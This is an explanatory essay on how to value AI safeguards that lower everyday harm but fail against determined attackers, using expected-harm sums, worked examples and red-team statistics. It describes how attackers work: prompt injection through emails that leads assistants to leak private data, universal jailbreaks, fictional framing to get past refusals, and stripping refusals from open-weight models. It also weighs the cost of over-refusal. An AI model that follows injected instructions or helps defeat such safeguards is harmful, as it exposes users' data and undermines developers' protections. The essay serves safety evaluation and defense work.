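# Valuing AI safeguards that change default behavior but fail under adversarial pressure

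## Safeguards, users and the two measures of harm

An AI safeguard is anything a developer adds to a system to make harmful output, or harmful use of its output, less likely. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce their own. These chatbots usually have several safeguards, such as training that makes the model refuse certain requests, standing instructions, filters, monitoring and account bans. Most of these are partial safeguards, meaning that they lower the rate of harm in ordinary use but someone who tries hard enough can defeat them. The value of a partial safeguard therefore depends a good deal on who is using the system and what they want from it.

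The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the tests and safeguards for a model released in July 2026, covers both everyday use and deliberate attacks. To forecast everyday behavior, OpenAI had the new flagship model write a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations, then graded the results automatically. It expected about 2 replies in 10,000 to break its rules on mental health, and between 8 and 9 in 100,000 to break its rules on harassment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, carried out the attacks. In every round, its testers found universal jailbreaks, reusable inputs that made the model help with many different forbidden cyber tasks, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expects to find similar ones.

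These two results are compatible, partly because they concern different things. The forecast describes how the model, without its filters, answers ordinary people on mostly ordinary subjects. The institute attacked the model and its filters together in one specialist field, and its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, which a real attacker could not. A parent who wonders what a child will meet in ChatGPT therefore learns very little from the institute's result, and the forecast is of little use to a bank's security team.

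### An average and a maximum

The default harm rate is how often harmful output occurs when nobody is trying to get around the safeguards. It is an average over the requests people actually send. The worst-case ceiling is the most harmful help a capable attacker can obtain with the safeguards in place. It is a maximum over all the requests someone could send, including strange ones no ordinary user would. The two measures also have different units, since the rate measures how frequent harmful events are and the ceiling measures how severe a single event could be.

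Either measure can change while the other stays almost the same. Suppose that a chatbot handles a million conversations a day and gives harmful advice in 20 of them. One attacker then finds an input that unlocks serious help with a cyberattack, and uses it once. The daily count rises from 20 to 21, which nobody would notice, but the ceiling on harm is far higher than the developer believed. Now suppose that the developer retrains the model, which cuts the harmful advice to 2 conversations a day but leaves the attacker's input working. Ordinary users get harmful advice a tenth as often, but the ceiling is unchanged.

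Developers already test differently for the two purposes. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured everyday safety with the model at its lowest reasoning settings, because most use happens at those settings. It measured dangerous capabilities at maximum reasoning effort, to get an upper bound on them.

A score on a set of difficult prompts is neither of the two measures, though readers can easily mistake it for one. The main safety benchmark in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consists of cases that existing models did not yet handle well, and the company warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A 5% failure rate on such prompts would not mean that 5% of real conversations go wrong, nor would it show what a skilled attacker could extract.

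### Where each safeguard acts

Some safeguards are in the system prompt, a set of overarching instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. Anthropic uses the system prompt on Claude.ai, its own chat service, to give Claude guidance on sensitive subjects such as suicide. Anthropic found in its safety tests that the safety instructions in that prompt improved the behavior of one recent model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Another company that builds an app on the same model may write a different prompt. The same model can therefore have different default harm rates in different products.

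Age-based settings also apply from the start. OpenAI tries to predict which ChatGPT users are under 18 and sets stricter limits for them in areas including sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance and access to age-restricted goods. It also trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with them, and the product encourages teenagers to take a break after long use. Anthropic instead requires Claude's users to be adults. Age prediction can mistake a child for an adult and apply the adult settings.

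An input classifier, a program that sorts text into categories and is often a small model, can check each message as it arrives. For biological, chemical and cyber risks, OpenAI runs two classifiers in sequence. The first, which is fast, checks whether the conversation touches one of these fields. If it does, a slower one classifies the danger a reply would pose and blocks the worst kinds. Classifiers can also help steer an answer without blocking it. When one of Anthropic's classifiers detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions to Claude's system prompt mid-conversation.

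Refusal training works inside the model. The developer trains the model on examples until it declines dangerous requests, or answers only the safe part, while still helping with harmless ones. Many developers add adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to handle them. This requires specific examples of failure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al.) describes the result as a cat-and-mouse game in which developers patch known weaknesses and attackers look for new ones.

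Other checks run while the model is writing or just afterwards. Output classifiers scan the text of the reply. OpenAI has added activation classifiers, which look for warning patterns in the model's internal computations. If they find one, the text stops streaming to the user until a second check decides whether the content is harmful. Some interventions add something beside the reply without changing it. According to Anthropic, the banner with crisis helplines that Claude's users sometimes see comes from a separate detection system, so it does not depend on Claude having answered well.

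When these filters are set cautiously, they refuse some legitimate requests, which is called over-refusal. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around its classifiers' targets, a range of benign and low-risk requests that the classifiers block in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. It made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. People such as nurses and security engineers will encounter over-refusal more often than most.

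The last group of safeguards acts across conversations and on accounts. A user can split a harmful project into steps that each look innocent, so developers also search for patterns over time. At OpenAI, accounts that pass certain risk thresholds may get deeper automated review and, in some cases, human review. The company can then tighten the account's filters, restrict certain capabilities, or suspend or ban the user. A ban cannot take back an answer the user already has, but OpenAI still relies on bans because it hypothesizes that somebody trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, and that frequent refusals and bans would get in the way.

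### Who is asking

In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar divide people into everyday users, casual adversaries, and skilled or well-funded adversaries. They argue that training the model mainly helps the first group. A slightly finer division is useful for judging a whole set of safeguards.

Ordinary users want nothing harmful, and any harm that reaches them is accidental, such as confident but wrong advice about a medicine. Vulnerable users, such as children or people in a mental health crisis, often ask the same questions, but an ordinary failure could hurt them badly. Casual misusers do want something harmful but will put little effort or skill into getting it. Narayanan and his co-authors give the example of a teenager who uses a chatbot to write dozens of bullying messages that seem to come from different people. Someone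 like this will use the product as it is and will not install and modify a model, so a refusal or a warning may be enough to stop them.

Determined attackers, who will spend time, money or skill on defeating safeguards, range from persistent novices with no relevant expertise to criminal groups and states. OpenAI's main biological scenario involves such a novice trying to acquire or make a known threat. The important measure for each attacker is uplift, meaning how much more they can do with the AI system than without it. Novices have a lot to gain from good instructions but are probably bad at extracting them. A state may have its own experts and can train its own model, so a refusal by a public chatbot could make little difference to it. But OpenAI's cyber scenarios assume that even mid-tier states lack some of the skills and resources needed for the largest attacks, so an AI system could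 give them uplift too.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, points out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that someone refused by one model will probably try several others. A regulator who knows only a single product's ceiling therefore knows only part of what an attacker can get.

Harmful output doesn't always come from a random error or an attack. A vulnerable user with no hostile intent can reach it simply by talking for a very long time. The conversation may begin with homework or loneliness and become darker over weeks, with each reply following naturally from the one before. In the difficult self-harm and violence cases that OpenAI uses for testing, the danger typically becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole, so a filter that judges messages one at a time can miss it.

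Claiming that the question is for a story can have the same effect. Often the claim is true, since novelists ask about overdoses and murders, but attackers also use fictional framing, and their wording may be identical. If a real novelist receives dangerous detail, the failure clearly belongs in the default harm rate. A harder case is a person in crisis who is refused and then says the question is for a story. This person has technically bypassed a safeguard by adding one sentence. Evaluators who count the case as a jailbreak, alongside the work of professional testers, will overlook the user the safeguard was most meant to protect.

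### Jailbreaks and other attacks

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give help that it would otherwise refuse. Many jailbreaks work for only one request. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain without being redesigned for each one. Testers define the term differently, so their counts may not be comparable. FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, whereas the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes attacks that work "across a range of malicious requests".

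Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks because serious misuse tends to take many steps. OpenAI estimates that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If every exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attacker would need far more effort and get worse results. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that even when a model complies with a harmful request, this may not indicate risk, since the information could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to understand.

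The attack success rate is the share of attacks that obtain harmful output. It means little unless the tester states the attacker budget, which is the number of tries, time or money the test allows. If each try has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker with 10 tries succeeds about 10% of the time, and one with 100 tries succeeds about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In its tests with attackers who adapt over several turns, OpenAI therefore counts the model as successful at a budget of *n* attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n*.

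In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system reads on an innocent user's behalf. Narayanan and colleagues describe an attacker who sends a malicious email to someone whose AI assistant has access to their mail. When the assistant processes the message, it may follow the attacker's instructions and hand over private data. An ordinary user is harmed, and how badly depends on the attacker's skill, so a default harm rate measured in attack-free conversations will leave this harm out.

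The two measures differ most for open-weight models, whose weights, the learned numbers that determine their behavior, anyone can download. Someone who uses such a model unmodified still gets the refusals that the developer trained into it. But the UK AI Security Institute notes that removing those refusals takes only basic techniques and few resources. Whoever runs the model can also switch off any filters around it. The developer has no account to ban and cannot patch a weakness in copies that it does not host. Bengio and colleagues add that nobody can recall the weights after release. The worst-case ceiling for such a model is therefore close to what it could do with no safeguards, even if it rarely harms the people who use it unmodified. A developer might lower that ceiling by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. The institute has seen early evidence that this can work,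 but considers it unclear how effective or well targeted it would be in practice.

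## How to calculate what a partial safeguard is worth

The default harm rate and the worst-case ceiling have different units, so we can't tell from these two numbers alone which of two safeguards does more good. We can convert both to a common unit, expected harm, which is the average harm that would result if the same situation arose many times. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of AI systems from an industry consortium, defines risk similarly, as the likelihood of a hazardous outcome combined with the severity of its consequences.

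### The expected-harm sum

For one group of users, expected harm is the product of five factors:

number of people × attempts per person × chance of harmful output × chance that someone acts on it × severity

An attempt here means any conversation in which harm could arise, whether or not the person wants it. Suppose a million people each have ten conversations a year with a chatbot about their medicines, which makes 10 million attempts. If 0.1% of the conversations contain dangerously wrong advice, that is 10,000 cases. If one person in twenty acts on the advice, that is 500 people. An evaluator who scores the average injury at 4 units gets a total of 2,000 units a year. Some outputs, such as an insult, do their harm as soon as someone reads them, so the fourth factor (one in twenty in this example) is 1 for those outputs.

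The evaluator repeats this for each group and adds the results. Keeping the groups separate matters because multiplying averages across them gives the wrong answer when the factors rise together. People in a mental health crisis, for instance, may be more likely than others both to receive a harmful reply and to act on it.

A safeguard's value is the amount by which it lowers the total expected harm, minus the value lost when it refuses legitimate requests. Refusal training and filters lower the chance of harmful output, while account bans lower the number of attempts. A spam filter that catches a scam email lowers the chance that the scam succeeds, even though it is separate from the AI system that wrote the email. Most safety tests measure only the chance of harmful output. MLCommons, for example, sends a system a set of hazardous prompts, first in plain form and then reworded adversarially,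 and records how often the replies violate its standard.

The other factors can be just as important. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates AI's effect on nine kinds of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. No single factor explained most of the added risk across the nine. The paper advises against using its exact figures for decisions, but the pattern suggests that evaluators who look only at refusals will miss part of the effect.

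### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million sensitive conversations with people who want nothing harmful, and 1% of those conversations go wrong, causing 1 unit of harm each. The chatbot also has 1,000 determined attackers, who all succeed and cause *w* units each. The total harm is 1,000,000 + 1,000*w* units.

Safeguard A cuts failures in the ordinary conversations from 1% to 0.1% and does nothing about the attackers. It prevents 900,000 units of harm, whatever *w* is. The harm that remains is 100,000 + 1,000*w*, so attackers cause most of it once *w* exceeds 100.

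Safeguard B does nothing for ordinary users but halves the attackers' success. It prevents 500*w* units, so it prevents more than A when *w* exceeds 1,800.

| Harm per successful attacker (*w*) | A prevents | B prevents | A's cut in total harm | Attackers' share of the harm left after A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900,000 | 5,000 | 89% | 9% |
| 100 | 900,000 | 50,000 | 82% | 50% |
| 1,800 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 32% | 95% |
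| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 500,000,000 | 0.09% | over 99.9% |

If *w* is a million, A prevents 900,000 harmful failures but reduces total risk by only a tiny proportion. A critic who cites the small proportion and a defender who cites the number of failures prevented are therefore both correct.

When *w* is between 100 and 1,800, attackers cause most of the harm that remains after A, but A was still a better first choice than B. With A in place, another tenfold cut in ordinary failures would prevent only 90,000 units of harm, so B is the better addition once *w* exceeds 180. A developer can often have both, so the ranking matters mainly when they compete for money, staff or users' patience.

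The example treats all ordinary failures as equally bad, which hides the harm to vulnerable users. Suppose that 1 million of the 100 million conversations involve a vulnerable user, for whom a failure causes 50 units of harm, and that A only halves their failure rate, from 1% to 0.5%. The overall failure rate with A is then 0.104%, almost the same as the 0.1% in the original example. But the 5,000 failures among vulnerable users cause 250,000 units of harm, while the 99,000 failures among everyone else cause 99,000. If a developer publishes only the overall rate, readers can't see that most of the harm falls on vulnerable users.

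### The cost of refusing too much

Suppose that A also refuses a million legitimate requests. If each refusal does 0.1 units of harm, A's net value falls from 900,000 to 800,000. If each does 0.9 units, it falls to zero. The harm varies a lot from person to person. A student may lose a few minutes, but someone in a crisis who gets a flat refusal may lose their only source of help that night.

Banks face a similar problem when they decide whether to let a login through. *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (2026) gives the rule for a bank that can only accept or reject: accept if the odds that the user is an impostor are lower than the cost of a false rejection divided by the cost of a false acceptance. The same rule works for a chatbot. If wrongly answering a request is 99 times as bad as wrongly refusing it, the system should refuse whenever the chance of harm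 is above 1%. At that threshold, it refuses 99 legitimate users for every harmful one, and the refusals prevent as much harm as they cause. If wrongly answering is only 9 times as bad, the threshold rises to 10%. This is a reason to set a lower threshold for requests about biological weapons than for requests for rude jokes.

The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, so that about 1% of the requests scored at 1% are harmful. Sometimes the system lacks the information to estimate them accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, point out that a phishing email, which tricks people into opening a malicious link, may look exactly like a normal work email. The malicious part is the linked page, which the model has no access to. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, so Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to rely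 on email scanners and lists of blocked sites.

### Why estimates of *w* differ so much

The weight *w* is the chance that an attacker who gets help will carry out the plan, multiplied by the damage if they do, and divided by the expected damage from one ordinary failure. Suppose that one ordinary failure in 10,000 contributes to a death, and that an attacker who gets help has a one-in-a-million chance of causing 100,000 deaths. The expected toll is 0.1 deaths for the attacker and 0.0001 for the ordinary failure, so *w* is 1,000 and A is better than B. If the attacker's chance is instead one in 100,000, *w* is 10,000 and B is better. Nobody has good enough data to distinguish between these two chances.

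Two people can agree about the most likely case and still rank the safeguards differently. Suppose both think *w* is almost certainly 10 but could be a million. One gives the high value a probability of 0.1%, so her average *w* is about 1,010 and she prefers A. The other gives it 1%, so his average is about 10,010 and he prefers B. The ranking changes at about 0.18%. Testing how often a chatbot refuses would not help them settle their disagreement.

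Expert estimates show the same difficulty. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate AI's effect on one attack scenario, hold a discussion, and then estimate again. The experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities of success, partly because a probability must lie between 0 and 1 while a quantity has no upper limit. They also disagreed more when they considered more capable AI. The least certain factors are therefore ones that a refusal test does not measure.

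### Accidents, attacks and catastrophes

The 2023 essay by Narayanan and colleagues is mainly about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgments of its replies. They credit this method with making chatbots fit for public use. A couple of weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta released a language model called Galactica and withdrew it within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense. They regard the training as one useful barrier among several against casual misusers, and none of these barriers has to be perfect. But they call it pointless against anyone who can write code or has even a small budget, because such a person can remove the training from an open model or pay someone to do it.

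In terms of the sum, they claim that training greatly lowers one factor, the chance of harmful output, for ordinary users but leaves it close to 1 for funded attackers. They don't claim that such attackers do little harm. They want society to lower the later factors in the product by protecting the places where attackers would use the output, such as social media and software code.

Their essay also implies that *w* is fairly low for a plain chatbot. They say a single failure in software security can be catastrophic and irreversible, while single failures in content moderation on social media usually do little damage, although they add up. They think a chatbot that produces objectionable text is more like content moderation. They expected this comparison to become less apt as AI systems gained autonomy and people used them for more consequential work.

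The argument is convincing for harms that an old open model can support equally well, such as crude disinformation. It is weaker when the attacker needs an ability that only the best closed models have, since removing the safeguards from a less capable model doesn't give it that ability. The essay leaves out filters that run as separate models, so it does not show that those are pointless too. *AI safety is not a model property* extends the argument to misuse that requires no jailbreak. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to any general rule and argues that developers have to judge case by case whether to change the model or the system around it.

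Security specialists often take a harsher view. Simon Willison, a software developer who has covered prompt injection since 2022, writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker's job is to find the 1% of attacks that get through. He argues that if websites' defenses against the standard attacks on databases failed 1% of the time, criminals would break into the sites almost immediately.

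Willison is right that a block rate means something different when an attacker can choose the inputs. Ordinary users do not search for inputs that defeat a filter, so one that stops 99% of the harmful replies they would otherwise get removes 99% of that harm. An attacker does search, and can reuse any input that works. The 99% is then only the filter's score on a set of test attacks, and is a poor guide to whether the attacker's next try will succeed. But Willison is writing about applications that outsiders can attack and that often have access to private data. It would be a mistake to give the same failing grade to a safeguard meant to keep a chatbot from giving teenagers bad dieting advice.

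A third view is that some harms are so severe that only the ceiling matters. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI models had gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The increase comes to about 1,200 expected deaths a year, and more if the epidemic were worse. If safeguards could prevent even a modest part of that, they would justify a great deal of over-refusal.

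The main objection is that getting help is only an early step. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that information about pathogens was already easy to find, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the weapon. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* accounts for such steps with a six-parameter model, which includes the number of capable and willing actors, their success rates, the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths. A small value at any step can make *w* modest even if the worst case is enormous. But troubleshooting is closer to laboratory work than looking up facts is, so AI may be improving at the steps whose difficulty used to protect people.

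The catastrophic view is therefore strongest as a claim about expected harm in a few fields. A jailbreak that produces alarming text is not enough to establish it. Even a very high *w* does not reduce what safeguard A does for ordinary users.

### Why prompt injection merges the two measures

The worked example treats ordinary failures and attacks as separate terms, but with prompt injection, the everyday harm rate depends partly on the best attack anyone can find. Suppose a million people have an AI assistant that reads their email, and a criminal sends each of them a message that takes control of 1% of the assistants. That makes 10,000 victims. If the criminal then finds a message that works on half of the assistants, there are 500,000 victims, even though neither the users nor the developer did anything differently.

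This is why Willison is strict about prompt injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he also dismisses products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. One public test went better than he expected. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it leak a secret. Willison reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. That is encouraging, but if the attempts were independent, the result is still compatible with a true success rate of about 1 in 2,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, a criminal who emailed a million such assistants would get into about 500. A professional might also do better than the volunteers.

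A developer can instead limit what a successful injection can do. Willison praises CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind in which one model turns the user's request into a short program without seeing any untrusted text. A second model reads the emails but cannot take actions. The system tracks where each piece of data came from, so if an email address came from an untrusted message, it can ask the user before sending anything there. This lowers the later factors in the sum even when the attack on the second model succeeds. However, someone has to write and maintain the rules, and users who see too many approval requests may start to approve everything.

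### Attackers who get through late

The worked example also assumes that a safeguard either stops an attacker or does nothing. In reality, an attacker may get through only after weeks of work, and some will give up first. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) base their calculation on this in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They first estimate how many people attempt a given kind of attack each year, how much damage a success does, how long attackers will keep trying, and how the chance of success grows with time. Paid testers then try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they spend evading the safeguards.

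The developer adds the time needed to evade the safeguards to the attackers' schedule. Suppose an attack takes 10 weeks with an unprotected model and evading the safeguards adds 5. Someone willing to spend 20 weeks can still succeed, but someone who would give up after 12 cannot. The developer averages the chance of success over all attackers, multiplies it by the number of attempts and the damage from a successful attack, and subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI system. The result is the system's uplift, measured in expected harm. A safeguard that every tester eventually defeats can therefore still have considerable value.

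This method suits long projects. It is much less useful for harms that take only a few requests, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge, and a published universal jailbreak could remove most of the delay for everyone at once. In their example simulation, risk crossed the developer's limit only about three months after such a jailbreak appeared, because novices still needed time to carry out their plans. A developer who reacted within a month would have been fast enough. But the simulation used illustrative numbers, and Clymer and colleagues describe it as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

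### An attempt to measure expected harm

In *Expected Harm*, Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026) bring the fourth factor into safety testing. They define expected harm as severity multiplied by the probability that the user carries out the harmful act, given the model's response. They cannot observe that probability, so they use execution cost as a proxy, which covers the expertise, equipment, time and legal difficulty involved. A language model scores each request's execution cost from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult), and they assume that a higher score means a lower likelihood.

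They first applied the scores to harmful requests from two large collections of real chatbot conversations. The average scores were 1.35 and 1.13, so most of what people asked for was easy to carry out. Requests in four widely used safety benchmarks scored about 1.5 times as high on average. They warn that developers who train against such benchmarks could create an "illusion of safety" by concentrating on rare, difficult threats.

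Chen and colleagues then compared refusals across cost levels and found that models refused high-cost, unlikely threats more reliably than low-cost, likely ones. One of OpenAI's open-weight models gave harmful answers to 6.9% of mid-severity requests at cost level 1 and to none at level 5. They call this pattern inverse risk calibration because, among equally severe threats, models should most often refuse the ones people are most likely to carry out.

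The finding about benchmarks is a good reason to test the requests people really send, but the proxy has several weaknesses. The model that scored the costs matched human labels exactly on 68% of 115 sampled requests and was within one level on 96%. More importantly, the scores are not probabilities. Level 5 might be ten times or a million times less likely than level 1, and Chen and colleagues give no conversion. The severity scale has the same problem, since it also runs only to 5, whereas *w* in the worked example could plausibly be anything from 10 to a million.

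The cost and severity scales also overlap. The labeling model's instructions for scoring severity include how much expertise an actor would need and whether the harm is feasible, which are already parts of cost. Some of the apparent effect of cost may therefore be an effect of severity. A further test, on the small open model Llama 3.2 3B, used a simple classifier to look for signs of refusal in the model's internal computations. The signal was strongest at cost level 5, followed by level 1, and weakest at levels 2 and 3. If models simply responded less to low-cost threats, the signal should have been weakest at level 1.

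What criminals do also depends on more than difficulty. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that attackers adopt AI when it fits their incentives, for example by making an existing operation cheaper. It reports that adoption was still low at the time, and suggests that tests of how fluently models write phishing emails may have measured the wrong thing. Some scammers may want a suspicious-looking message so that only the most gullible people answer it.

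Finally, the formula leaves out uplift. An evaluator would also need to know how much the model's response raises the likelihood of execution. A threatening message is easy to send, so that likelihood is high. But the message is also easy to write without a chatbot, so preventing the model from helping may change very little.

### Substitution and marginal risk

Substitution, in which a blocked attacker gets the same help from another model, reduces the value of a safeguard. Safeguard B stops 500 attackers, but if 400 of them get equally good help elsewhere, it prevents only 100*w* units of harm, even though the developer would still record 500 blocked attacks. B is then better than A only if *w* exceeds 9,000, instead of 1,800.

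Substitution varies by group. A person who would have received bad medical advice by accident doesn't look for it in another chatbot, so substitution barely reduces A. Casual misusers might try one other popular product and then give up. For determined attackers, the safeguard's value depends heavily on how good the alternatives are. Pushing them to a much less capable model still prevents harm. If an equally capable model will be freely available in six months, the safeguard mainly delays them by six months. The evidence on how often attackers switch comes from incidents.

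Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what already exists. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to assess it for open models. The evaluator identifies the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and the defenses that exist without the model. Next, the evaluator presents evidence that the model adds risk, assesses how easy the added risk is to defend against, and states the assumptions behind the assessment. Of seven earlier studies the paper examined, six did not cover all of these points.

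They tried the method on two threats. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI as well. That judgment was about the models of early 2024, and they expected marginal risk to change as capabilities grew. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models made these images much easier for non-experts to produce, even though photo editing software had existed for decades.

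The calculated value of a partial safeguard depends on the baseline, and developers can choose one that makes them look good. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list baselines including human performance, the state of the world in an earlier year, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. They are most worried about comparisons with a competitor's model. If two companies offer equally dangerous help, each can truthfully say that strengthening its own safeguards would change little while the other's stay weak, yet if both strengthened theirs, the help would disappear. Risk can also build up gradually. If companies accept ten successive 5% increases because each looks minor, total risk rises by 63%.

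A fixed historical baseline avoids this drift. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that such a baseline gives consistent standards but could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Whichever baseline a company chooses for attackers, it can't discount accidental harm on the grounds that competitors' models cause it too. Williams and colleagues point out that harms such as bad health advice probably grow with the number of people exposed. If one chatbot gives its users dangerous advice, a second one that does the same harms additional people.

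### False reassurance

The calculation so far holds the other factors fixed, but a safeguard may change them if people behave differently once they believe a system is safe. Suppose a clinic has a nurse check a chatbot's replies before patients see them, and the nurse catches 95% of the dangerous ones. If the failure rate is 1%, dangerous advice reaches patients in 0.05% of conversations. The developer then installs safeguard A, which cuts the failure rate to 0.1% as promised, and the clinic decides it no longer needs the nurse. Dangerous advice now reaches patients in 0.1% of conversations, twice the earlier rate.

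Trusting a safeguard against attacks can also lead people to take more risk. Narayanan and colleagues call it "extremely dubious" to treat a model's training as the main defense when the model has access to personal data. If a company gives an assistant access to customers' bank accounts because it blocked 99% of test attacks, a successful attack becomes less likely but more severe, and the increase in severity may be much larger. An evaluator would have to find out which other protections people dropped and which new risks they took because they trusted the safeguard, then subtract the resulting harm along with the harm from over-refusal.

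## Adversarial tests: what it costs to break a safeguard

In an adversarial test, people or programs try to get harmful output from an AI system. Developers often call this red teaming. Each test combines a set of harmful requests, one or more attack methods, a limit on the attacker's resources, and a judge, which is the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. Changing any of these can greatly change the result, even when the safeguards stay the same.

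Some testers check whether any attack works at all, which bears on the worst-case ceiling. Others run thousands of attacks and publish a success rate, which helps estimate one factor in the expected-harm sum, the chance that an attacker's attempt produces harmful output.

### How repeated tries add up

If each independent try has a 1% chance of breaking a safeguard, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 69 tries and a 63% chance within 100. If the developer cuts the chance per try to 0.1%, the attacker needs 693 tries for an even chance. The better safeguard doesn't stop anyone who is willing to continue, but it makes the attack take about ten times as many tries. That could be decisive if each try takes an expert an hour or risks an account ban, but it matters very little if a script can send 693 messages overnight.

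The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of working, but real results don't fit it exactly. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported how often prompt injections from a set of strong attacks succeeded with 1, 10 and 100 tries. The table compares those figures with the formula's predictions.

| Tries | Reported success | Prediction if every try had a 4.7% chance | Prediction from an invented mix of easy and hard targets |
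|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 33.3% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The gap at 100 tries probably arises because some targets are much easier than others. In the invented mix, half of the test scenarios break on 9% of tries, another 15% break on 2% of tries, and the remaining 35% never break. The easy scenarios break early, so more tries on them add nothing, and the impossible ones limit the total. Other mixes would fit about as well. Tries that resemble each other would have a similar effect, because if one fails, the others probably will too.

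An average of 4.7% therefore understates the danger for someone whose AI assistant does one of the easily attacked tasks and overstates it for someone whose assistant does only resistant ones. We also can't tell from the three figures whether the last 37% of scenarios are safe or would fail after 10,000 tries. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than predicted by any formula that assumes fixed chances of success.

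OpenAI reports the same calculation as a success rate for the defender. Its "worst-case defender success rate" is the share of cases in which the model withstands every attempt in the budget. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts would score 99% at a budget of one and 37% at a budget of 100. Despite its name, this rate differs from the worst-case ceiling, because it covers only the attackers OpenAI built, at the budgets OpenAI chose, and a more skilled attacker might get further.

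GPT-6 Astra's measured resistance to attack depends heavily on the test and on how many tries the attacker gets. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections hidden in third-party content, up from 96.23%. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran 1,810 selected attacks on a version of Astra with its safeguards on. It estimated that an attacker with 15 tries per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A failure rate of 0.21% per try would add up to only about 3% over 15 independent tries. The two tests used different attacks, so the results don't contradict each other. But a company deciding whether to give Astra access to its email would underestimate the risk if it considered only the 99.79% figure.

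### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and the tests measure those quantities accurately. They draw an analogy with medicine, where nobody would call a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

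In one earlier study, jailbreak researchers reported that their own method succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival method on 31%, against the same model. But they collected 392 answers per request for their own method and kept the most promising, while the rival got only one answer. If each answer had a 1% chance of success, 392 answers would include at least one success about 98% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone by sending 160 requests to Llama 2, an open model Meta released in 2023, without a jailbreak. They collected 50 answers to each request, using a setting that makes answers vary widely. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as a success. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% against the same model with about as many tries. The two judges were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but much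 of that method's apparent effectiveness may have come from the number of tries.

Many of those 160 requests were also barely harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answers all ten would appear to fail every time, even though most people would not object to several of its answers.

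The judge's mistakes distort the rate as well. On average, a test reports:

(true success rate × share of real successes the judge recognizes) + (true failure rate × share of failures the judge wrongly counts as successes)

Suppose that attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and that the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. For the first system, the judge correctly labels 90% of the successes but also counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the reported rate is 60%. For the second, it correctly labels 76% of the successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the reported rate is 46%. The second system looks considerably safer, though the two are equally vulnerable.

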